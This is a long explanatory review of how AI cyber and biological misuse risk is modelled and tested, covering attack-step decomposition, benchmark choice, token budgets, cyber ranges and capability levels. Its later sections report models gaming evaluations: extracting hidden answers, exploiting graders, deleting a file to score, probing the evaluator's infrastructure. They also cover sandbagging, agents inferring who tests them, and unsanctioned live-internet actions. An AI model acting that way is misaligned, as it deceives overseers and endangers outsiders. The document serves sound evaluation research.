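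The team picked the nine scenarios partly because it expected AI to provide uplift in them. This saves effort, but it means the scenarios are not a random sample of cybercrime. If AI turns out to raise the risk in most of them, that would be weak evidence of its effect on cybercrime as a whole.

The nine scenarios also leave out the fourth type of target, transport and emergency services. The team measured all harm in dollars for simplicity, while acknowledging that cyberattacks can kill people. A dollar figure would poorly capture much of the harm from an attack on an ambulance service.

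### Splitting an attack into steps

The team broke each scenario into steps using ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' observed behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It is organised into tactics, which are the attacker's goals, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. The version they used has 14 tactics, and a ransomware attack could involve all of them.

A gang might look for firms that run a vulnerable program (reconnaissance), rent servers and prepare its malware (resource development), break in through the program (initial access) and run its own code (execution). It sets up a way back in after a restart (persistence), gains administrator rights (privilege escalation), hides from security software (defence evasion), steals passwords (credential access), maps the network (discovery) and spreads to other machines (lateral movement). Meanwhile, it directs the malware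 from outside (command and control). It gathers the files worth stealing (collection), copies them out (exfiltration) and encrypts the originals (impact).

Real attackers may skip tactics, repeat them or use them in a different order. The team could have avoided this problem by mapping every route through one specific network, as security engineers do with an attack tree. They decided against it because one network can't represent the variety of real ones, data on specific networks are scarce, and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers.

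A tactic becomes a step in the model only if failing at it would stop the attack. The model treats each step as either a success or a failure, and the attacker has to succeed at all of them. The team admits that this is crude. For example, an intruder who gets in but leaves traces has succeeded at initial access, yet is more likely to get caught later.

Reconnaissance and resource development fit this scheme particularly badly. An attack that fails at either step never starts, so the team sometimes set their chance of success at 100% and counted failures as fewer attempts. But an AI system could make reconnaissance much better without making it more likely to succeed. For example, a gang with better information picks richer victims and writes more convincing emails. The model can only represent this improvement as a higher chance of success at some later step, and only if the person estimating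 that step remembers to include it. Results from a test of reconnaissance skill therefore don't correspond to any single step in the model. Neither do results from a test of planning, because an AI system that tells a confused attacker what to do next might help at every stage.

The team splits a tactic into techniques only where four conditions favour it: different techniques need different measures of AI ability, the techniques are essential to the scenario, enough is known about how attackers proceed, and the tactic could be a bottleneck. A step that nearly always succeeds is not worth splitting. Initial access by a state is not worth splitting either, because outsiders often don't know how states get in.

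Techniques can combine in three ways. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of tricking an employee and a 20% chance of exploiting a software flaw, and an AI system raises the second chance to 40%.

| How the techniques combine | Chance without AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AND: the attacker needs both | 6% | 12% |
| OR: either is enough, and the attacker can try both | 44% | 58% |
| CHOICE: either is enough, but the attacker can try only one | 30%, by tricking the employee | 40%, by switching to the flaw |

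The OR figures assume that the two attempts are independent, so the chance without AI is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2. The AI system is equally good at exploiting flaws in all three rows, so it would get the same test score in each. But it doubles the attacker's chances in the first row and raises them by about a third in the other two. If the attacker in the last row sticks to tricking employees out of habit, the AI system does not change their chances.

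Some criminals carry out only part of an attack. The password thieves in the third scenario finish when they put the passwords up for sale, before most of the harm happens. The team had to make rougher assumptions about what the buyers would do, and modelled only one possibility, ransomware. They suggest that future work could link the thieves' scenario to a ransomware scenario, so that the output of the first becomes the input of the second.

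### How finely to divide the steps

Murray and colleagues see good reasons to divide an attack into small steps. An expert can estimate a narrow step without weighing several considerations at once. Small steps also show which part of an attack contributes most to the risk, and they suit benchmarks, most of which test narrow abilities.

The main argument against detailed models is that they omit whatever their builders didn't think of. An expert who estimates how often states get into a certain kind of network can draw on the states' track record, which includes intrusions by methods the expert has never heard of. A model built from estimates for individual methods leaves those out.

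Suppose an analysis lists three independent ways in, with chances of 20%, 20% and 10%, so the chance that at least one works is about 42%. A fourth independent way that nobody listed, with a chance of 20%, would raise the true figure to about 54%. Risk modellers can add a "leak" term to allow for missing routes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity and say they don't claim to have covered every path.

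Small steps cause problems even when the list of steps is complete, because two experts who estimate the same sub-step may imagine different attacks. Combining their estimates can then describe an attack that neither had in mind.

They also take a lot of the experts' time. The model of ransomware against a small firm has ten factors, and each expert estimates every factor at five levels of AI ability, which makes 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. Splitting each factor in two would make 100, not counting the second round, in which experts revise their answers. The team saves some work by not asking for new estimates where the chance of success without AI is already at least 85%.

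Their rule of thumb is to keep splitting steps until an expert can estimate each one, but to stop where records show how often a step succeeds but not how attackers do it. This seems right for estimating risk, but it is less helpful for choosing tests, since an evaluator can't tell from a step as broad as "initial access" what to put in the exercise.

### Matching a benchmark to each step

Once the steps exist, each factor needs a key risk indicator, a measurable quantity on which to base the estimate. Murray and colleagues considered red-teaming (experts trying to provoke harmful behaviour), experiments with people, and incident reports. They regard the first two as the most comprehensive evidence, but both are expensive and apply only to the model tested. Incident reports involving AI were too scarce. They settled on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that evaluators can run cheaply on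 each new model, and looked for five properties:

- *Unsaturated.* The best models still fail many of the tasks, so scores can tell models apart.
- *Validated.* Other researchers use the benchmark and trust it.
- *Relevant.* The tasks resemble steps in the scenarios and are reasonably realistic.
- *Statically scored.* No AI system grades the answers, because replacing the grader would change what a score means.
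- *Rankable.* The tasks have an order of difficulty, so the hardest one a model solves can stand for its overall ability.

For the nine-scenario study, the team looked at 24 cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them. Many used multiple-choice questions, which don't resemble carrying out an attack, and others used a language model as the grader. The team based each factor on one of two benchmarks.

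*Cybench* has 40 capture-the-flag tasks in cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), forensics and exploitation. It measures each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. This measure is noisy, because an easy but tedious task can take a long time and the fastest team may not be typical. *BountyBench* uses 40 real security flaws from programmes in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The model has to detect, exploit or patch a flaw in real code.

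When the team ran its risk models in October 2025, the best AI systems solved roughly 55 to 60% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. GPT-4o had solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. When scores rise this fast, a benchmark can become saturated soon after someone builds a risk model around it.

BountyBench also lacked a reliable order of difficulty, because tasks with large rewards aren't always hard. The team had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, merged the rankings, and asked an expert to check a subset. This conflicts with the ban on AI graders less than it seems to, since the team needs to rank the tasks only once. But a new model may solve a "hard" task while failing an "easy" one, and then its hardest solved task is a poor summary of what it can do.

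The team's rule was to match each step with the benchmark that had the most relevant tasks. There were only two benchmarks to choose from. The team generally used Cybench for steps involving cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that involved exploiting flaws in working systems. All other steps had to be matched with one of the two as well.

The most serious mismatch is in social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information). Two of the nine scenarios rely on phishing, but the team found no suitable benchmark for social engineering. They assumed that a model's success at technical tasks gives some indication of its ability at other tasks.

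That assumption matters a great deal for the scenario in which hobbyists send phishing emails, because that scenario had the largest estimated increase in risk from the AI systems of the time. The estimates came from language models playing the part of experts, which justified the increase by saying that AI can write personalised emails and collect information about victims. This reasoning is plausible, but it relies on general knowledge about AI systems, and no score on Cybench or BountyBench could have established it. If the next model wrote far more persuasive emails but solved no additional technical tasks, its scores would give the estimators no reason to change their estimates.

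Knowing that a benchmark is missing is still useful to people who build tests. None of the 24 cyber benchmarks in the collection suited one of the most common ways into a company. Without a list of steps, this gap is easy to overlook because 24 benchmarks look like good coverage.

### Looking for the expensive steps

Rodriguez and colleagues think AI's main danger in this field is that it could make the expensive parts of an attack cheap. Finding an unknown flaw can take an expert months, which has kept some attacks out of reach for most criminals. They suggest that evaluators could track the cost of a basket of attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

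Rodriguez and colleagues used reports of past breaches and more than 12,000 instances of attackers in over 20 countries trying to use AI to choose seven attack types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The methodology paper calls these attempts "AI-powered cyber incidents", which overstates them. The examples it lists are mostly modest, such as looking up a published flaw, getting help with a script, or making a fraudulent email more persuasive.

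Rodriguez and colleagues divide attacks into the seven phases of the defence company Lockheed Martin's Cyberattack Chain, instead of ATT&CK's 14 tactics. Ten offensive-security experts at Google studied 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage of 2010 and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. For each phase, the experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at $500,000 a year. They then looked for bottlenecks, which they define as phases that take at least 10% of the resources for an attack.

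| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malware or other means of attack) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (the theft or sabotage itself) | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Thirteen attacks are a small sample, and one of them, the 2020 SolarWinds espionage operation, raises the average cost of "actions on objectives" from $16,500 to $525,000.

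Reconnaissance is the second most expensive phase here, but the SaferAI team sometimes treated it as certain to succeed. Both can be right, because a step can be slow and expensive yet almost never fail. An evaluator who chooses tasks by cost would test reconnaissance early, while one who chooses them by probability of success might not test it at all.

The two measures also behave differently when AI improves one step of an attack. The total cost is the sum of the costs of each step, so if AI eliminated the cost of weaponisation, an attack with the average cost profile would still cost 64% as much as before. The overall chance of success is the product of the probabilities for each step, so if AI turned a step with a 1 in 10 chance into a certainty, ten times as many attacks would succeed. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because they apply to more kinds of risk and don't require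 converting time, money and knowledge into a single unit. They regard the approaches as complementary, and concede that cost may give a simpler notion of uplift.

Costs estimated from famous attacks have another weakness. An attack usually becomes famous because it worked, so a sample of 13 famous ones contains little information about where attackers normally fail. The experts also imagined a skilled colleague at Google doing the work, so the table shows only an expert's costs. Installation takes such a person almost no time, but an amateur might never manage it. The phases that take an expert the most time may not be the ones where a beginner needs help.

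The 10% rule also depends on how finely one divides the attack. Weaponisation is the largest bottleneck at 36%, but if Lockheed Martin had split it into four equal phases, each would take 9% and none would count as a bottleneck. For this reason alone, applying the rule to ATT&CK's 14 tactics would probably produce a different list of bottlenecks.

According to the plan, evaluators would build a test for each bottleneck in a realistic simulated network and measure how much time, skill and effort the AI system saves. In practice, Rodriguez and colleagues selected 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from the existing library of a security company, Pattern Labs, and reported the share that the model solved. That share does not measure those savings, because a solved challenge might save an attacker ten minutes or two weeks.

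An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges. That total is now dated, but the pattern across skills is more informative. The model solved 40% of the challenges in operational security (avoiding detection and identification), 30% in malware development, 11% in reconnaissance and 6% in exploiting flaws. Existing evaluations had concentrated on exploitation, where the model was weakest, and often ignored evasion, where it was strongest. There were too few challenges per skill for the exact percentages to mean much. Still, the pattern is a good argument for starting from the whole attack, because someone who started from the available tests would have had no reason to notice that evasion was often left out.

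### Building the questions from the threat

Cyberattacks leave plenty of records, but biological attacks are rare. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) write in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* that, to their knowledge, no builder of biological benchmarks has ever planned or carried out such an attack. These builders therefore have to rely on a few past cases and on deduction.

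The Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework derives new questions from an analysis of the threat instead of relying on existing benchmarks. It covers only bacterial threats so far and has five levels. *Categories* are the broad kinds of activity in an attack, *elements* are their parts, and *tasks* are specific activities within an element. *Queries* are what an attacker might need to ask to complete a task, and *prompts* are the exact words an evaluator gives the model. Evaluators can trace each prompt back to the part of the threat it came from and can add up results at any level. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025), the second paper in the series, covers generating the benchmark itself.

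The framework responds to three problems that Ackerman and colleagues see in earlier question sets. The first is that unconnected questions can produce a misleading score. If a model answers only 25% of a large set correctly, but those answers together give fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task, the score understates the risk. Goemans and colleagues saw a similar weakness in combined scores, and scoring each task separately avoids it.

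Earlier sets also didn't distinguish enough between different attackers. A state might want help with advanced techniques, while a small extremist cell would ask about basics. Ackerman and colleagues consider the less skilled groups important because they are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from an AI system's help. But their questions may look just like a harmless beginner's.

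The remaining problem is that much of an attack isn't biology. Attackers have to decide to attack, choose a target and keep their plans secret. Ackerman and colleagues want benchmarks to cover the decision to attack too, since access to a capable model might make someone more confident of success. In the SaferAI models, this effect would appear in the number of attackers, which neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures.

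Ackerman and colleagues claim that their hierarchy captures the links between the parts of a threat. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI agents for biological research, criticises the hierarchy for still being mainly task-centred and for lacking an explicit escalation scale and a model of the full life cycle of misuse. The criticism is partly justified, because a hierarchy shows which tasks belong together, but an evaluator also needs to know which tasks an attacker could skip and which depend on others. The AND, OR and CHOICE rules provide that information for cyberattacks. A biological framework would need similar rules before anyone could use its scores to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds.

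### Do past attacks predict the next ones?

Every method here relies on past events to some degree. The SaferAI team prefers attacks that have happened before, and Rodriguez and colleagues work from historical cases and records of what attackers have already tried to do with AI. The AI records are biased toward what AI could do at the time. Attackers don't keep using a model for a task it always fails, so an ability that arrives next year will be missing or rare in this year's data.

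Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may favour historically common scenarios. Experts suggested to them that AI might produce entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with AI-powered worms. Murray and colleagues reply that they are looking only 12 months ahead, and that novel scenarios probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over such a short period.

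This is convincing as a claim about the number of attacks. Criminals have working methods and little reason to abandon them within a year, and AI can make a familiar fraud cheaper without the criminal inventing anything. It is less convincing as a claim about harm. Suppose that 2% of next year's successful attacks are of a new kind, and that each does 50 times as much damage as an ordinary one because nobody has prepared for it. Those attacks would cause about half of all the damage. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total where rare disasters dominate, and recommend modelling such disasters separately.

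The 12-month horizon also suits decisions about hosting a model better than decisions about publishing its weights. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can repeat the analysis every year and restrict the model if new kinds of attack appear. Once a company publishes the weights, it can't take them back, so it has to consider what attackers might do with them for as long as the model remains useful.

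A longer horizon doesn't make unknown attacks easier to model, though. The nine-scenario study distinguishes attacks that people can describe but haven't seen, like the amateur's attack on the power plant, from attacks that nobody has thought of. The SaferAI team concludes that modelling the second kind would need a different approach from theirs.

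## Automated tests and their settings

After evaluators choose a task to stand for a step in an attack, they must decide which tools the model gets, how long it can work, how many attempts it has, and how its work is scored. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, varied only the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) that a model could use on each of its hacking tasks. When AISI raised this limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of the tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI had earlier estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the same increase would take about 13 months of AI progress.

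### Matching the setting to the attacker

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend starting from the decision that the test will inform, then defining the attacker, the critical ability and the threshold in turn. In their example, an official has to decide whether to allow an AI system that might help people attack critical infrastructure. The official is worried about software developers who work at a plant but have no security training. These insiders already know the plant and have access to its network, so evaluators don't need to test whether the system can help with reconnaissance from outside. They need to test whether it can write code that spreads between machines and does damage. Gekker and colleagues suggest a threshold of a 10% success rate against the security products that such plants must install.

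The conditions of the test should depend on the attacker in the same way. The table compares the data analyst from the power plant example with a state's hacking team.

| Part of the setting | What should determine it | Data analyst with $1,000 | State team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which models the attacker can get | The public release | Stolen or unreleased versions too |
| Safeguards | Whether the attacker can get round them | On, but with publicly known tricks for bypassing them | Off |
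| Tools and scaffold (the program that lets the model act) | What the attacker can build or download | A free, ready-made agent | A custom agent, specialist tools and further training |
| Internet access | Whether the attacker would be online | On | On |
| Token and time budget | The attacker's money and patience | Hundreds of dollars, several weeks | As much as still improves the score |
| Attempts | The number of targets, and whether a failure alerts them | Many, if any plant will do | Few, if only one target matters |
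| Hints | What the attacker already knows | Only what a beginner could supply | An expert's advice |
| Scoring rule | Whether partial help is enough | The whole task | Each step separately, since the team can do the rest |

As an exception to the safeguards row, evaluators need to turn safeguards off for the analyst too for an inability argument. With safeguards on, a test measures the risk that remains if nobody bypasses them, which Gekker and colleagues call residual risk.

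In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured twelve commercial models' knowledge of chemical and biological hazards separately from their resistance to persistent requests for help. They assumed an attacker who uses a company's model over the internet and has general scientific literacy but no specialist training or laboratory. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance. Some of the protection came from filters run by the provider, which silently dropped up to 78.6% of requests. Someone who stole a model's weights would not face these filters.

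Internet access involves a harder trade-off. If an exercise asks a model to find a security flaw that is already public, a model that is online can look the flaw up. The exercise then measures its ability to use known flaws instead of finding new ones. Cutting the connection prevents the lookup, but Gekker and colleagues point out that real attackers are online. Cutting it also doesn't help if the solution was in the training data. They cite a model that wrote out a command and its output, including the correct flag, without running the command.

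Evaluators can use the risk model to settle some of these cases. If the worry is that the analyst will exploit an old flaw the plant never fixed, looking it up is part of the attack, so the connection should stay on. If the worry is new flaws, evaluators need an exercise that nobody has published.

An open connection can also put outsiders at risk. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) notes that the models' safety filters were off, and quotes AISI's finding of 19 instances in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. These actions targeted real people and organisations. The setting that best represented a capable attacker thus also led agents to act much like real attackers. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

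Scoring rules can understate or overstate what a model can do. A model that carries out 90% of a procedure correctly gets zero under a pass/fail rule, although a human attacker might easily finish the job. Cybench can therefore also give credit for sub-tasks, which Gekker and colleagues consider better suited to risk models in which AI helps a person. They also describe a debugging task that gave points for producing the same content as a certain file. The AI system deleted the file, produced nothing, and got a nearly perfect score.

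### What ten failures rule out

In the power plant example, the AI system gets ten attempts at each exercise. Suppose it fails one exercise all ten times. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10, which is 5% when p is 26%. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures therefore rule out only success rates above 26%.

An attacker may also get more tries than the evaluators did. With a 10% success rate and 20 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. A system with a 10% success rate would fail all runs in a ten-run test about 35% of the time.

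| Test runs, all failures | Highest success rate still compatible (95% bound) | Chance that an attacker with that rate succeeds at least once in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 70% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,170 | 0.26% | 5% |

Running an exercise 1,170 times would cost $11,700 at $10 a run, which is about AISI's average for long hacking tests. Doing this for all 40 exercises would cost $468,000. Evaluators can save money by running some exercises more times than others. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that repeats a test until the estimate is precise enough.

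The arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false. An attacker who tries the same plant 20 times may alert the staff on the first try, and if the plant doesn't have the flaw the attacker needs, trying again won't help. Attempts on 20 different plants are closer to independent.

Test runs can also fail for the same reason. If a faulty tool prevents the model from submitting its answer, 1,170 failures are no more informative than one. Evaluators therefore read transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviews 6,390 of them and reports refusals and faults in tool use, either of which can make a model look less capable than it is.

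### How much effort is enough

Removing such faults is the easy part of capability elicitation. Evaluators also have to find prompts, tools and a scaffold that suit the model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) describes the purpose of elicitation as finding the upper limit of what people can use a model to do. Stopping short of that limit is called underelicitation. A pass rate alone doesn't reveal it because, as AISI notes, evaluators can't tell from the rate whether someone could engineer the model to solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would gain. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluators, now covers elicitation experiments in its step-by-step guidance for outside testers.

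The best recent measurements concern token budgets and repeated answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual, summarised each model's earlier work when it became too long to process, and allowed up to 999 answers per run. The table shows the average gain from the extra tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
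|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large, but HealthBench gained almost nothing even when its budget was made more than 600 times as large. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models.

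Evaluators therefore have no standard correction to add to a score from a small budget. According to AISI, this is because extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an exploit. Hacking fits this description well. On AISI's capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving as they approached the 50-million-token limit. A small budget is especially risky in hacking evaluations, even if it is adequate for medical questions.

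Letting models answer repeatedly also raised scores, by 6 to 17 points depending on the benchmark, when McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any correct answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points with feedback after each answer on whether it was right, and only 9 without it. An attacker trying to break into a computer gets this feedback immediately, but somebody following a model's instructions for growing a bacterium may wait weeks for it, or never learn which step went wrong. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. This stricter rule seems more appropriate when the attacker can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

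At least for hacking, an attacker's lack of money probably doesn't justify testing with a small token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a joint study with the security company Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. The data analyst's $1,000 would pay for about 100 average runs. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have missed abilities that an amateur could afford. An amateur is less likely to lack the money than the skill to set up a good agent or an account that the provider won't close.

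The same study found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. AISI illustrates the danger with a hypothetical model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which works out at about 5.4 points per doubling. An evaluator using a 10% threshold would class this model as safe at 2 million tokens, although doubling the budget once would put it above the threshold.

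Irregular has suggested measuring the *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and one in ten works, each success costs $100. The cost per success is high for small token budgets because almost no runs succeed. It rises again for very large budgets because the extra tokens are spent on runs that are already hopeless. The lowest point is useful for a risk model about criminals, who can compare it with what a victim would pay. It is less useful for a risk model about a state, which might be willing to pay a thousand times as much for one particular target.

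When the attacker being modelled is a state, evaluators should keep raising the budget until the score stops improving. METR (2026) gives a related rule for reporting results: a raw score is fine if more spending barely changes it, but otherwise the metric has to account for spending. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, it is only a lower bound and can't support a claim that the model is unable to help a well-funded attacker.

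### When a model underperforms on purpose

Larger token budgets and more attempts do not reveal what a model can do if it is *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on a test. A sandbagging model can fail with any number of tokens, and its performance curve then flattens as it would at a real limit. A thousand failed attempts would tightly bound its success rate during tests, but not its success rate for an attacker.

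A model that underperforms in tests is dangerous only if it performs better elsewhere. To do worse only in tests, it has to recognise them, and current systems pick up a surprising amount about their surroundings. In April 2026, AISI reported on an open-source agent it had placed in an isolated test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out AISI's name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. The agent therefore had information it would need to underperform only in tests, but this doesn't show that it did so.

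Evaluators don't yet have a standard check for sandbagging, although AISI published a comparison of ten detection methods in December 2025. Until there is a dependable method, a low score from a model that can recognise tests is weaker evidence than the same score from one that can't.

### A simulated company network

The Last Ones, AISI's best-known cyber test, avoids some weaknesses of short exercises. It is a cyber range, a simulated network on which an agent can carry out a long attack. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

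In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 runs, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later version from the same model's development) finished 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

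Ten runs per checkpoint are too few to establish that going from three successes to six reflects a doubling of ability. The 95% interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one. If the two were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance in about 37% of comparisons with the same total number of successes.

A second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement. It focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The older checkpoint never finished it, while the newer one did in 3 of 10 runs. The older checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network and never reached the industrial systems, so AISI warned that its failure didn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking them.

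The ranges also leave out much of a real attack. According to AISI, they begin when the attacker already has access to the network, and they have no active defenders or defensive tools. The agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access. In the power plant example, success on The Last Ones would be evidence mostly about the middle of the attack, when the attacker moves from one machine to the next. It would not show whether the analyst could get into the network or whether the staff would stop the attack in time.

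These omissions make the ranges easier than a well-defended network, but they may matter less for a small firm. AISI also let several models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform, with the same detection systems as the original. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. This was only one product in one exercise, and the agents were looking for configuration mistakes, not trying to take over a company. Still, a firm that relies on a similar product may not be much better protected than the simulated network.

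### Three time horizons for one model

METR summarises a model's ability to work alone as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This measure replaces the formula in METR's 2024 protocol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

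In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended on how it scored cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained exploits designed to reveal the hidden tests used to grade it.

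| How METR counts runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

A run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure assumes it couldn't, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Discarding the run avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The highest figure produced by these three methods is at least 24 times the lowest.

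An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR could interpret that result using two risk models, automated AI research and AI systems that copy themselves and escape control, and judged the model a low-risk step. METR considered none of the three numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied that the model was not far beyond its competitors. That conclusion is plausible, but a trend is poor evidence of whether a particular model has departed from it.

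The right scoring rule depends partly on the risk. If the worry is that a model could automate AI research, METR's usual rule makes sense, because a faked result doesn't help the research. For hacking, a model that breaks into the grading system has shown the relevant skill, even though it hasn't done the assigned task. It would be better to report such runs separately than to count them simply as failures.

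AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) found that every model it checked tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI used another AI model to search the transcripts and regards the rates as lower bounds. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and when AISI questioned them afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

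One exercise was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test infrastructure. Searching the internet for a solution was another common form of cheating. It breaks the rules of an exercise, but a real attacker would see nothing wrong with it. Evaluators therefore need to decide before the test which shortcuts the risk model allows.

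### From scores to capability levels

Evaluators have to convert many separate scores into one level to compare a model with the capability levels in a safety framework. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025), by Irregular (also known as Pattern Labs), describes a simple method. Irregular sorts the tasks for one skill by difficulty, runs each several times, and plots the success rate at each difficulty. The curve normally starts near 100%, drops in the middle and ends near zero. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a cut-off chosen in advance, such as 10%.

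The choice of cut-off matters a great deal. Suppose a model has these invented success rates, and that its level is the hardest one at which it still reaches the cut-off:

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98% | 85% | 45% | 12% | 4% |

With a cut-off of 50%, the model is at level 2. With Irregular's example of 10%, it is at level 4.

Irregular lets evaluators choose the cut-off, but they could derive it from the risk model. For an even chance of succeeding at least once, an attacker with one try needs a 50% success rate per try, while an attacker with 20 independent tries needs only about 3.4%. A 3.4% cut-off would put the same model at level 5. A single cut-off for all attackers will therefore be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

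The next step is to compare the levels with what an attack requires. Irregular allows for several routes to the same harm, each with its own set of minimum levels. For example, an attack on a company might need either level 3 at exploiting flaws and level 3 at moving through a network, or level 4 at phishing and level 2 at moving through a network. A model poses the risk if it meets every requirement in at least one set. A model that excels at phishing but can do nothing else meets neither set, but a small improvement at moving through a network could complete the second.

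The same level name can mean different things at different organisations. AISI describes apprentice-level tasks as those that need less than a year of experience, whereas the cybersecurity apprentice in Goemans and colleagues' template has one to three years. A model that reaches "apprentice" on AISI's scale may still fall short of the template's threshold.

The method also fails when a model does well on even the hardest tasks. The curve then never falls to the cut-off, and evaluators learn only that the model is at or above the top level. AISI's shorter hacking exercises have become saturated in this way. Six of them would take an expert more than eight hours, and the longest would take 12. Even with only 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

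A saturated test can still show that a model has crossed a threshold within the test's range, but not whether it has crossed a higher one. Suppose a developer requires stricter access controls for models that match an expert, and plans to withhold any model that matches a state's best team. If an expert can solve the test's hardest exercise, a model that has crossed only the first threshold will get the same perfect score as one that has crossed both.

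AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens partly to delay the point at which success rates become too high to calculate a time horizon. Without the limit, they are already too high. The limit also makes models comparable over time, though AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do. The resulting time horizon is a reasonable way to track progress, but it shouldn't serve as a threshold for misuse, because attackers don't have to observe the limit.

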